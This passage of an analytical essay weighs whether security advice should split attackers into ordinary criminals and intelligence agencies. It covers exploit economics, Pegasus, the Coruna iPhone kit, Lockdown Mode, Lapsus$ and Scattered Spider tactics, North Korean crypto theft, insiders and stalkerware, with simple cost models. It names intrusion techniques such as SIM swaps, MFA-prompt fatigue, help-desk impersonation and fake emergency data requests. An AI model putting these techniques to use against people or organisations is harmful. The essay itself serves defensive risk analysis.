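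Anderson gives the example of phone tapping in Paris. Following one suspect with radio equipment is skilled work, and the followers lose the signal perhaps a quarter of the time. Antennas on an embassy roof cost more to install but can collect everyone's calls. The NSA's index of the software running on internet machines has a similar effect, because an operator can see at once which exploit works on which machine.

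However, the marginal cost should include the risk of exposure. If each use of an exploit has a 1% chance of revealing it, and losing it would cost the agency $1 million, each use adds an expected cost of $10,000 to the $2,000 in staff time. This reconciles RAND's point with Weaver's remark about not risking a million-dollar zero-day on a nobody. By contrast, reading one more person's traffic from an existing cable tap adds almost no risk of discovery, so it can be worth doing to nearly anyone.

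### HTTPS and two kinds of surveillance

HTTPS makes cable taps much less useful because it encrypts pages and messages that anyone tapping the cable could otherwise read. A tap still reveals which servers people connect to, when and for how long.

To read traffic encrypted with HTTPS, an agency normally has to get the content at one end of the connection. It can demand the data from the company, as under Prism, or attack the user's device. An NSA system called Quantum attacks devices by injecting data into a target's web traffic, which can redirect the browser to a server that tries to take it over. Each such attack needs a target and carries some risk of discovery. HTTPS stops most of an agency's bulk reading of traffic, but only complicates its attacks on a particular person.

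Protection against bulk reading depends on good encryption. In 2015, cryptographers suggested that a state could break a form of key exchange then common on the web, because so many sites relied on the same few large prime numbers. Breaking one of them would be very expensive, but the state could then read a great many connections at little extra cost. Encryption also has to cover the whole route. The NSA and GCHQ used to collect Google and Yahoo data as it passed unencrypted between the companies' data centers. The companies rushed to encrypt those links after the press revealed this in 2013.

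HTTPS has become much more common since Mickens wrote. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS protected 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95% to 99% by around 2020, with little growth since. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that gives websites free HTTPS certificates through Let's Encrypt, reports that the share in Firefox rose from below 30% to around 80% worldwide in about five years. In the United States it is close to 95%. ISRG suspects that much of the remainder is traffic inside organizations.

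The few percent of visits that are still unencrypted matter most to people an agency has already targeted. Thompson and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit to redirect a browser, and that attackers have used such visits to compromise particular victims. Google therefore planned to make Chrome ask permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS, starting in October 2026.

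## How agency-grade attack tools reach other users

Since 2015, agency-grade attack tools have reached other governments and criminals through leaks, theft by insiders and an industry that openly sells phone hacking. A prediction made that year on Schneier's blog, that people leaving intelligence work would sell their techniques, has held up well. The spread of these tools undermines claim C, that no important attacker lies between ordinary criminals and intelligence agencies, because people of no interest to a leading agency can now face such tools.

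### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker who could connect to a vulnerable computer run programs on it without a password or any action by the user. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers, who had been leaking NSA tools since 2016, published the exploit.

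On May 12, hackers released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread between computers. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. Within days WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded at least $300 in bitcoin from each victim. In England it disrupted at least 80 hospital trusts. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins halted most of the spread on the first day by registering a web domain that the program checked before running. In June, Russian military intelligence used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack that wiped computers at companies around the world and, by a White House estimate, did about $10 billion of damage.

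No basic precaution reliably blocked EternalBlue while the NSA kept the flaw secret. By the time WannaCry spread, a routine update that blocked it had been available for 59 days, though many large organizations would still take longer than that to install one.

### Spyware that governments can buy

A government that can't develop its own exploits can buy spyware from private companies, which also sell the service of running it. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Once Pegasus is on a phone, the customer can read messages, copy files, track the owner's location and turn on the microphone. Encrypted messaging apps don't protect the messages, because the spyware reads them on the phone itself.

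Pegasus can arrive by a zero-click attack, which takes over a device without the victim doing anything. Such attacks are possible because a phone has to process an incoming message before its owner sees it, for example by decoding a picture. If the decoding software has a flaw, a specially made file can take control of that software.

In 2021, the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found FORCEDENTRY, an exploit made by NSO Group, on a Saudi activist's iPhone. It sent PDF files disguised as GIF images through Apple's iMessage. A flaw in the image decoder let the exploit use the decoder's operations for combining pixels to build a simple computer in the phone's memory, which ran the next stage of the attack. The exploit also got around BlastDoor, a barrier that Apple had added to contain malicious messages. Google researchers who analyzed the exploit ranked it among the most sophisticated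 they had ever seen and compared NSO's abilities to those of a handful of states. Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021.

NSO said it sold only to government agencies, for use against criminals and terrorists, and that it had 60 such customers in 40 countries. In July 2021, a group of newspapers and Amnesty International reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had allegedly selected as possible targets. The list included numbers for journalists, opposition politicians, relatives of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and French president Emmanuel Macron. NSO disputed what the list was, and a number's presence on it doesn't prove that anyone hacked the phone. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found traces of infection or attempted infection on 37.

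WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for trying to infect about 1,400 devices through WhatsApp's messaging service, as Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019) reported. WhatsApp's investigation identified more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among the targets. Few of these people would have been worth a leading agency's effort, but each mattered to some government that could afford to buy the attack.

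### An iPhone kit that reached criminals

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces an iPhone exploit kit that spread beyond governments, which until recently seemed to be the only users of such tools. Coruna contains 23 exploits, which make up five complete chains. They work on iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) through 17.2.1 (December 2023). Victims only have to visit a web page.

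Google observed three groups using the kit in 2025:

- In February, a customer of an unnamed surveillance company used part of it in a highly targeted operation.
- In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including shops and local services. The sites delivered it only to selected iPhone users in a particular area.
- By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake financial websites, which attacked vulnerable iPhones wherever their owners were.

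The criminals were after money, so their software looked for cryptocurrency in at least 18 wallet apps and searched people's notes for phrases such as "bank account." The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, quotes the phone security company iVerify calling this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

Google does not know how the Coruna kit passed from one user to another, but thinks there is an active market for secondhand exploits. The kit may have come from the US government. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two former employees of the military contractor L3Harris say that its hacking division, Trenchant, built at least part of Coruna. Peter Williams, a former Trenchant employee, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling at least eight of the company's exploits to a Russian broker, according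 to Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). Investigators believe the broker was Operation Zero, which the US Treasury sanctioned in February 2026.

Nobody has publicly shown that Williams sold Coruna, so that sale can't yet be linked to the Russian attacks in Ukraine. The sale also doesn't explain how a surveillance company's customer came to have Coruna. Even without that link, the Williams case confirms the 2015 prediction, because someone inside a firm that makes tools for Western governments sold them.

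Like EternalBlue, the kit was much easier to stop by the time criminals had it. Apple had fixed the newest flaw it exploited with iOS 17.3 in January 2024, nearly two years before the fake financial sites appeared. Anyone who had installed that update was safe from Coruna. The surveillance company's customer was using the same flaw more than a year after the fix, which supports Weaver's view that governments often use cheap methods on less important targets.

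Two weeks after its report on Coruna, Google Threat Intelligence Group published one on DarkSword, another iPhone exploit chain that several groups had adopted.

### Green's case against security nihilism

Security nihilism is the view that trying to stop determined attackers is pointless because they will always get in. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued against it in *A case against security nihilism*, published on the blog Cryptography Engineering in July 2021, just after the Pegasus list came out. He had seen security experts respond to the revelations by saying that perfect security doesn't exist and that Apple could hardly be blamed for losing to such a well-funded attacker.

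Green agrees that Apple can't prevent every attack, but thinks it has the easier job of making mass use of exploits uneconomical. Targeted exploits existed before NSO, whose innovation was to make them available to governments that could never have developed their own. It could do this because the expected cost of replacing lost exploit chains was low enough for customers to use them widely. NSO could afford to lose a chain when Amnesty or the Citizen Lab occasionally caught someone hacking a human rights lawyer.

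Apple could make such attacks riskier to launch and more expensive. Green pointed out that iMessage accepted complicated files from strangers and decoded them with code in memory-unsafe languages, where a programming mistake can let an attacker overwrite memory that should be off limits. Green wanted Apple to rewrite most of that code in safer languages, use features of the phone's processor that make such mistakes harder to exploit, and collect more data about programs behaving strangely. Green hoped that eventually only a few very rich governments could launch such attacks, and that they would do so carefully.

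### How many targets a budget buys

Green gives no figures, but a simple model with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Assume that an attacker who is exposed loses the whole chain and has to buy another:

targets per year = budget ÷ (cost per target + chance of exposure per use × cost of a new chain)

Suppose the attacker has $25 million a year, spends $20,000 on each target and would pay $5 million for a new exploit chain. If each use has a 0.1% chance of exposing the chain, the expected loss is $5,000 per target. Each target then costs $25,000 in total, so the budget covers 1,000 targets. If better detection raises the chance of exposure to 2%, the expected loss rises to $100,000 per target and the budget covers about 208.

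| Chance of exposure per use | Cost of a new chain | Full cost per target | Targets per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | $25,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $30,000 | 833 |
| 2% | $5 million | $120,000 | 208 |
| 2% | $10 million | $220,000 | 114 |

Doubling the price of an exploit chain barely changes the number of targets while exposure is rare, but cuts it almost in half once exposure is common. This suggests that Apple gains more from catching attacks than from making exploits expensive, at least at first.

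The attacker with 208 targets would also lose about four chains a year, up from one. Even a rich attacker may struggle to find four replacements in time.

The model overstates how much an attacker loses when an exploit chain is exposed. Coruna, for example, still worked on phones that hadn't been updated. Attackers can also reduce their risk by avoiding people who are likely to notice them.

### Would governments simply pay more?

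About a week after Green's post, security practitioners Connolly, Ptacek and Adrian debated it on the podcast *Security Cryptography Whatever*, in the episode *NSO group, Pegasus, Zero-Days, i(OS|Message) security* (2021). They agreed that nihilism was wrong but disagreed about what Apple could achieve.

Thomas Ptacek doubted that Apple could match a state within the next few years, however much it realistically spent. Ptacek already ranked Apple among the world's three biggest investors in software security, and thought even $10 billion might not help if there weren't enough people to hire. Ptacek also thought the price of exploits barely matters to governments, because most of the money in an intelligence operation goes on staff and travel, and the alternative to hacking a phone is to have a team follow its owner around the clock. If governments will pay any plausible price, making exploits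 more expensive might even help NSO, which takes a cut.

In the model above, an attacker facing a 2% chance of exposure needs $120 million a year to get back to 1,000 targets. That is about 3% of the Pentagon's 2020 budget for cyber operations, so Ptacek is surely right about the United States. The cost is a much bigger problem for a small country's police force.

There is some evidence that ordinary customers have to ration their targets, because they pay to hack a limited number of phones at a time. At the 2025 trial in WhatsApp's lawsuit, an NSO executive testified that the standard price for European customers had been about $7 million for the ability to hack 15 phones at once.

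David Adrian similarly argued on the podcast that even if higher costs made NSO richer, its customers might be able to go after fewer people each year, which he would count as progress. Deirdre Connolly thought Apple could compete for exploits by paying researchers much more than its top reward of about $1 million. Adrian replied that Apple could never buy them all, since a hacker in the Chinese military, for example, can't choose to sell to Apple.

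Ptacek noted that brokers often pay for an exploit in installments that stop when it no longer works. The seller bears part of the loss if the exploit is exposed. A broker may never pay the full headline price of $3 million, so comparing it directly with Apple's rewards is misleading.

Ptacek was the most optimistic of the three about rewriting everything on the phone in memory-safe languages, which would be expensive. Adrian cited research that about 65% of flaws in large programs come from memory mistakes. Ptacek thought the share was above 80% for the kinds of flaws that spyware needs, and that removing memory flaws would break nearly every existing exploit chain.

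The arithmetic supports this. If an exploit chain needs three flaws and a rewrite removes 65% of all flaws at random, only about 4% of existing chains would still work (0.35³). Attackers would look for new combinations, but they would have far fewer flaws to choose from. Ptacek mainly objected to the amount of work such a rewrite would take, since Apple would have to replace almost everything.

### Lockdown Mode's record so far

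In July 2022, a year after Green's post, Apple announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who may face commercial spyware. It turns off many of the features that attackers use. The phone blocks most types of message attachments, some web technologies, and FaceTime calls from anyone the owner hasn't called in the past 30 days (Adorno, 2026, *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode*). Most people would find these restrictions annoying, and Apple recommends the setting to very few.

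In March 2026, Apple said it knew of no successful commercial spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, the head of Amnesty's security lab, had seen no evidence of one either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*. In August, the Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) reported that Apple still had not seen a case.

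This is an impressive record, since people who turn on Lockdown Mode are unusually likely to be targets. But researchers can only count the infections they find, and good spyware is hard to detect. Attackers' behavior is better evidence that the setting works. Coruna stops running if it detects Lockdown Mode. In 2023, the Citizen Lab reported that phones in Lockdown Mode had for a time warned their owners of an NSO zero-click attack in progress. An attacker can lose an exploit chain because of such a warning, so it makes sense to avoid people who might receive one.

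On November 3, 2026, the security research team Calif showed that Apple's Lockdown Mode can fail. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes the attack, which starts when the owner of an iPhone 18 Pro accepts a malicious PDF through AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices. The attackers then control the phone, and installing the iOS 27.2 update doesn't remove them. Calif has not shown whether the attack also works on a phone that already has the update.

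The demonstration doesn't contradict Apple's claim, which was about real spyware attacks. The victim also had to accept a file, and by default iPhones accept AirDrop files only from contacts. But a website might be able to deliver the PDF. Stefan Esser, a member of the team, said that in Lockdown Mode a PDF from the web browser opens in the same app.

Esser dismisses Apple's statements about the setting as mostly marketing, because the setting can only turn off features, strengthen other protections, or make a zero-click attack require a click. On Green's view, that last change would be a considerable success. An attack that needs a click fails whenever the victim is careful, and it leaves a message or file that the victim can forward to the Citizen Lab. The attacker therefore needs more attempts and is more likely to be exposed on each one.

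### Memory protections

In September 2025, Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, which builds on one of the processor features Green had asked for. The chip gives each block of memory a tag and checks that a program has the matching tag before it can use the block. An exploit that tries to use a block without the matching tag will usually crash the program. The crash stops the attack and can leave a trace for investigators, so exploit chains become harder to build and easier to detect. The protection needs recent hardware, though, so it will take years to reach most people.

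Calif got past Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on a Mac in spring 2026, with help from an AI model. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) reports that the team found the flaws on April 25 and presented a working exploit to Apple by mid-May. The exploit was one part of an attack on a computer, not a complete remote attack on a phone. By the time Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to the company since March, according to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. In October, the team moved on to phones. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) presents demonstrations from a conference in Paris, including a one-click attack through Signal.

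The speed suggests that replacing a chain may be getting cheaper, which would weaken Green's strategy. Suppose that exposure in the model stays at 2% but a new chain costs $500,000 instead of $5 million. The full cost per target falls to $30,000, and the $25 million budget covers 833 targets again, which undoes most of the gain from better detection. However, Calif gives its discoveries to Apple, and spyware companies can no longer use a flaw once Apple fixes it.

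### Courts, sanctions and the market in 2026

Governments have done more about spyware than the little that Green expected. In November 2021, the US Commerce Department restricted American companies from selling technology to NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru. By July 2022, Fortune (2022) was describing hard times for the industry. In 2024, the Treasury sanctioned people and companies behind Predator, a rival to Pegasus.

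In December 2024, a federal judge in California ruled for WhatsApp in its lawsuit against NSO, finding NSO liable for hacking. The following May, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages and $445,000 in compensation. In October 2025, the judge reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

The jury's award was about $120,000 for each of the 1,400 devices, enough to affect whether hacking them was profitable, but it was reduced to about $3,000 per device. The ban probably matters more because it makes using a valuable way into phones legally dangerous for NSO, though it doesn't bind other companies.

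Pegasus remained in use despite all this. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone used it in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement. Apple sent a warning to a prosecutor who had investigated official corruption. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, called this the country's biggest wave of spyware surveillance yet (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*).

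In October 2026, the Citizen Lab traced infections with Candiru's spyware at the broadcaster Al Jazeera to targeted online advertisements that needed no click, according to eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026).

Closing one spyware company would leave many others. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries that take part in the spyware market, including investors and suppliers as well as the companies that make the products.

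Green's argument is about how many people the industry's customers target each year. Nobody outside the industry knows that figure, so the number of attacks might be falling, rising or staying level. The closest public substitute is the warnings Apple has sent to suspected targets since 2021. Users in 110 countries received them in the summer of 2026, and the Citizen Lab's John Scott-Railton called the scale and geographic spread of the public reports "pretty unprecedented." In late October, Apple sent another batch to users in 99 countries, according to a researcher's count in deCourville (2026), *Apple Sent Out iPhone Spyware Alerts In 99 Countries*. Members of Germany's government and parliament were among the recipients.

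More warnings could mean that attacks are increasing, that Apple is catching more of them, or both. If Apple is catching more attacks, attackers should be losing exploit chains faster, as Green wanted. But the targets in Serbia were a university rector and a prosecutor, so hacking a phone evidently hasn't become so expensive that customers save it for terrorists and heads of state.

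## Attackers who fit neither tier

Governments that buy spyware are intermediate attackers: basic precautions do not reliably stop them, but they lack the full means of a leading intelligence agency. Claim C, that no important attacker lies between the two tiers, would be doubtful even if nobody sold spyware. Attackers differ in their resources, the access they start with and what they want, and someone near the bottom in one of these can be near the top in another. The split instead puts every attacker on one line from weak to strong, with a wide gap in the middle.

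### Teenagers inside large companies

Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), which the US government commissioned, puts the known membership at eight to 10 people, mostly in Britain and Brazil, including some minors. The board found no link to any state and no use of zero-days. Lapsus$ still published about 37 gigabytes of source code reportedly from Microsoft and 190 gigabytes reportedly from Samsung. Joyce, a member of the board, writes in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023) that the hackers used "surprisingly low-cost and well-known techniques."

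One technique was the SIM swap, which moves a victim's phone number to a SIM card the attacker controls. Lapsus$ would take over a phone company employee's account, use the company's customer-service tools to make the switch, and then have a website send the victim a login code, which went to the attacker instead. The group also advertised for insiders, offering up to $20,000 a week for access that would let it carry out swaps. Hackers in this circle wore employees down by sending login prompts late at night until somebody approved one. They also phoned help desks, pretending to be employees who needed a new password.

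Some members of Lapsus$ posed as police to get customer data from companies. US law lets companies hand over this data immediately when the authorities report a threat to someone's life, so the hackers sent fake emergency requests. This gave them, by fraud and on a smaller scale, the kind of access that the NSA had legally through Prism.

The board says that companies that used an app or a token as a second factor, rather than text messages or phone calls, were especially resilient, as were companies that quickly detected suspicious account activity. This finding comes largely from interviews, and some victims declined to take part, so it doesn't show how much each measure contributed. Lapsus$ also tried to take over phone accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department staff, but failed because those accounts had extra protections.

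Herley's argument that attackers give up when they can't make a profit doesn't fit Lapsus$ well. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had no evidence of anyone paying the group a ransom, although other experts had seen some victims pay. The group seems to have wanted attention and amusement at least as much as money. It let its followers vote on whom to attack next. At least once, hackers of this kind boasted about a break-in while it was still going on, and the company cut them off before they finished copying its data.

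Scattered Spider, a similar network of English-speaking hackers, was more interested in money. Krebs on Security reports that US prosecutors tied two of its young British members to $115 million in ransoms. That could buy dozens of the iPhone exploit chains that Weaver priced at up to $1.5 million. The group often used stolen passwords, SIM swaps and deception instead, presumably because those methods worked.

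In 2024, the same two members, teenagers Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers, broke into Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport. The trains and buses kept running, but 148 internal systems became unavailable and recovery cost £29 million, according to The Record's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced to 5.5 years*. All 27,000 employees had to come into an office to reset their passwords. The attack began when somebody deceived the help desk, according to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack*. This would have been harder under an ordinary rule that help-desk staff must call people back on a number already on file, or ask a manager to vouch for them, before changing their logins.

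A London court sentenced Jubair and Flowers to five and a half years in prison in July 2026. Britain's National Crime Agency says arrests in September 2024 significantly disrupted the group, and Microsoft reached a similar conclusion. Nobody faced charges over GCHQ's attack on Belgacom, so the risk of prison is one difference between criminals and agencies. That risk doesn't always deter criminals. Investigators say Flowers was in the middle of hacking two American healthcare companies when police first arrested him.

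### A state that steals for money

Around October 29, 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. The FBI had already blamed TraderTraitor for stealing about $1.5 billion from Bybit, another exchange, in February 2025.

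Binance says the intruders spent months getting in, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). The company says they used a tampered download for software developers, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, the systems that hold and move its cryptocurrency. The theft itself took only minutes, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026).

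These hackers work for a state but, like ordinary thieves, they want money. That weakens two of the reasons to think agencies will leave most people and companies alone. One is that agencies have limited staff and money and have to save them for important targets, but the proceeds of one theft can fund the next. RAND's sources estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, so the Binance theft brought in roughly eight to 16 times a year's spending, before the cost of laundering the money.

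The other reason was that most people and companies have nothing an agency wants. But a cryptocurrency exchange can be a target for the money it holds, even if it has no state secrets. Radcliffe (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, notes that US agencies regard stolen cryptocurrency as a major source of funding for North Korea's weapons programs.

Cryptocurrency also makes it easier to turn access into cash, because a transfer is normally final. The thieves still have to launder what they take. After the Binance theft, they spent days swapping the funds in thousands of apparently automated transactions, while the FBI published their wallet addresses and asked the industry to block them. The less money they manage to cash out, the less reason they have to attempt another theft.

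The Bybit attackers hacked a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. They then altered the web page where Bybit's staff approved transfers, so the staff saw a routine payment while authorizing a very different one. An independent device that displayed the real transaction in readable form would have given the staff a chance to catch this.

Separate computers for handling recruiters' files and for working on wallets would probably have helped Binance, as would a compulsory delay on unusually large transfers. A delay of several hours gives people time to notice a theft that would otherwise take minutes. It only works if nobody can switch it off from the engineers' devices, since the attackers reached those devices.

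### People who already have access

An insider already has access. In the earlier formula, p × v > c, the cost of an attempt (c) is therefore close to zero and its chance of success (p) is close to one, even if the insider knows little about hacking.

*Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter by Adkins, Huska and Barnason in a book by Google engineers, describes several cases with very different motives. Prosecutors accused a General Electric engineer of hiding the company's files inside photos and emailing them to a personal account. The engineer and a business partner in China allegedly planned to make cheaper versions of the company's turbomachines and sell them to the Chinese government. In 2008, several hospital workers in Los Angeles lost their jobs for looking at patients' files, including those of celebrities. A man fired for poor performance deleted 23 of his former employer's virtual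 servers, and the company lost important contracts.

Outsiders can also recruit insiders. Lapsus$ offered them $20,000 a week, and governments recruit insiders too. US agents caught the Mexican drug cartel leader El Chapo after winning over his system administrator, according to *Who Is the Opponent?*. A small gang and a superpower can therefore end up using the same employee's login, so the company needs the same defenses against both.

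Adkins and her co-authors recommend giving people only the access their job requires, requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions, reviewing logs, and being able to restore whatever someone destroys. Hospitals can limit staff to the records of patients they are treating and check who opens the rest. At the company that lost 23 servers, backups or a second approval for mass deletion would have limited the damage.

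Suppose that each employee has an independent 2% chance of accepting a bribe, and that the attacker manages to make an offer to everyone with access. The chance of finding enough willing people is then:

| Employees with access | One person can act alone | Two people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |

Requiring two people doesn't help much when 100 have access, because at least two of them would probably take the money. It helps a lot once the company has cut the number to 10. The calculation leaves out the honest employees, each of whom might report the offer, so it probably makes bribery look easier than it is. But people who approve requests all day may stop reading them, and then the attacker needs only one accomplice.

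### A partner who holds the phone

The figure that USENIX printed with Mickens's essay lists "Strong passwords" as the solution to an ex-partner who breaks into an email account. This works if the ex has to guess the password. But its strength makes no difference if the ex watched the victim type it, set up the account for them, or uses a computer that is still logged in.

Other basic precautions can fail for the same reason. A text-message code or a login prompt goes to the phone, which the partner may be holding. A passkey stored on that phone generally works for anyone who can unlock it. Google's figures on targeted attacks are of little use here because they concern attackers logging in from elsewhere.

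An abusive partner can also buy stalkerware, spying software that Adkins and colleagues say can cost as little as $20. Once the partner installs it or tricks the victim into installing it, it can secretly record sound and video. Someone with physical access can therefore get, for $20, some of the capabilities that NSO's customers pay millions for. Abusive partners have fewer resources than any other attacker in this section, but they can be harder to keep out than Lapsus$.

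The measures that help are still fairly ordinary, but the order matters. The victim first needs a device the partner has never handled, because stalkerware on the old phone could reveal the new passwords. From the new device, the victim can change the passwords, log out every other device and replace each account's recovery phone number and email address. Suddenly losing access will also alert the partner, so someone who fears violence may first need a plan for their physical safety, which Mickens's advice doesn't cover.

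### Sorting attackers by motive or by skill

Security specialists had more detailed classifications before and after Mickens wrote. Ross Anderson's in *Who Is the Opponent?* is based on motive and has four classes:

- governments acting for reasons of state
- criminals who mainly want money
- researchers who look for flaws for fun, for money or out of social conscience
- people with personal motives, from bullies to stalkers

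Anderson thinks big service companies such as Google have to worry about all four of his types of attacker, while most companies and individuals face only some of them. This is a useful corrective to the two-tier split because people first consider who would want to attack them, and then how strong that attacker is. Researchers have no obvious place in the split, since they may be very capable but usually report what they find.

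The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, ranked attackers by skill and money. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) came out the year before Mickens's essay and has six tiers:

| Tiers | What the attackers can do | What the board says about defense |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Exploit known flaws, with other people's tools (I) or their own (II) | Good defenses can work |
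| III and IV | Discover new flaws, alone or in well-funded teams | Fixing known flaws is not enough, so defenders must also limit the damage |
| V and VI | Spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in products that are otherwise secure | Full defense is impossible, so the country also needs deterrence |

The top and bottom rows roughly match Mickens's two groups. The middle row contradicts claim C because it describes attackers who get past routine patching but lack some of a great power's capabilities. Tier IV explicitly includes both criminals and states.

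The board's example of the highest tier resembles the pager operation. Between 1976 and 1984, the Soviet Union got 16 modified IBM typewriters into US diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad, where hidden devices in them transmitted nearly everything that staff typed. The United States found out only because an allied intelligence service tipped it off, and about 25 NSA engineers then had to work six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the modification.

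The board says that the tier describes what attackers can do and doesn't predict what they will do. High-tier attackers use the simplest method that works, much as Weaver described, which also lets them hide among ordinary criminals. A company therefore can't tell which tier sent a phishing email, but stopping it may defeat an agency's first attempt. States may also employ criminals as proxies and give them better tools.

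Good defenses against the lowest tiers are also hard to maintain. The board thought basic attacks could be stopped in principle, but the Pentagon, which runs the best-funded military in the world, was not stopping them. Its own test teams, using attack tools that anyone could download, disrupted military exercises so badly that the organizers typically had to restart them without the hacking.

This section's attackers fit the two systems as follows:

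| Attacker | Anderson's class | Defense Science Board's tier |
|---|---|---|
| Lapsus$ | Criminals, though some may have cared more about fun or fame | I or II, judging by its tools |
| North Korean thieves | Governments by employer, criminals by motive | Probably IV |
| Fired employee who deletes servers | Personal motives | None |
| Abusive partner | Personal motives | None |

Lapsus$ is hard to place in the board's system. The board was thinking of spies when it listed bribery as a Tier VI method, alongside blackmail and physical access, but Lapsus$ offered bribes on a public messaging channel. Insiders and partners don't fit anywhere on the scale because their strength comes from access they already have. Like the board's scale, RAND's five grades, OC1 to OC5, rank attack operations by capability.

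Anderson's classes account better for people who act out of revenge or jealousy, but one person can belong to more than one class. Adkins and colleagues illustrate this with Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean whom the United States charged in 2018 over a series of attacks. Prosecutors accused Park of helping to create the WannaCry ransomware and of taking part in the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which was meant to stop the release of a film. They also linked Park to attempts to steal millions of dollars through the SWIFT bank-transfer system and to break-ins at electric utilities, presumably for spying or sabotage. If the charges are true, Park was a thief, an extortionist and a government agent.

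Park's case is also a reason not to base defenses on guesses about who the attacker is. A bank wants to stop fraudulent transfers whether the money would go to a criminal or to a missile program. Motive is more useful for predicting what an attacker will target and whether they will stop if the attack becomes harder or more expensive.

### When two tiers are enough

The existence of intermediate attackers doesn't by itself make the split bad advice. What matters is whether they attack a given person or company often enough, and do enough damage, to justify defenses beyond the basics. The usual way to work this out is to add up the expected loss from every kind of attacker:

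expected loss per year = sum over attackers of (attempts per year × chance of success × loss)

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has taken the basic precautions and is considering extra measures, such as security keys, stricter help-desk checks and two-person approval, which would together cost $100,000 a year.

| Attacker | Attempts per year | Loss per success | Chance of success: basics → extra | Expected yearly loss: basics → extra |
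|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | $50,000 | 0.1% → 0.1% | $10,000 → $10,000 |
| Intermediate | 0.05 | $10 million | 80% → 30% | $400,000 → $150,000 |
| Agency | 0.001 | $10 million | 95% → 95% | $9,500 → $9,500 |
| Total | | | | $419,500 → $169,500 |

An intermediate attacker tries only once every 20 years on average, but the measures still save $250,000 a year and are well worth $100,000. If the attacker tries once a century (0.01 attempts a year), they save $50,000 and the company should not buy them. The break-even rate is the cost of the measures divided by the loss they prevent per attempt:

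$100,000 ÷ (0.5 × $10 million) = 0.02 attempts per year

So two tiers are enough for this company if it expects an intermediate attacker less than once every 50 years. The answer also depends on the price of the measure, since a $10,000 measure that worked equally well would be worth buying if an attack came once every 500 years.

The agency row doesn't affect the decision because the agency is equally likely to succeed with or without the measures. Raising its attempts a hundredfold would add almost $1 million to the expected loss in both cases, which still gives no reason to buy them. Mickens is right that the Mossad is no reason to buy a defense that can't stop it. But the defense may be worth buying to stop other attackers, and claim D, that people should do the basics and stop, doesn't account for this.

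Nobody knows the attempt rates well. A company might reasonably estimate its own at anywhere from 0.005 to 0.1, a range that includes both answers. If a $10 million loss would put it out of business, it should pay more than the formula suggests, for the same reason that people buy fire insurance. Cheap measures are easier to decide on because they are worth their cost across nearly the whole range.

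The case for the split is much stronger for individuals. Suppose extra measures would cost someone $500 a year in money and trouble, and would again cut an attacker's chance of success by 50 percentage points. If a successful attack would cost them $20,000, the measures break even at one attempt every 20 years. Thomas and Moscicki estimated that only one user in a million faces the hired hackers who go after single accounts. If that is roughly the yearly rate, the measures would be worthwhile only for someone with at least $1 billion to lose. Most people are far below break-even, so Mickens's advice is about right for them.

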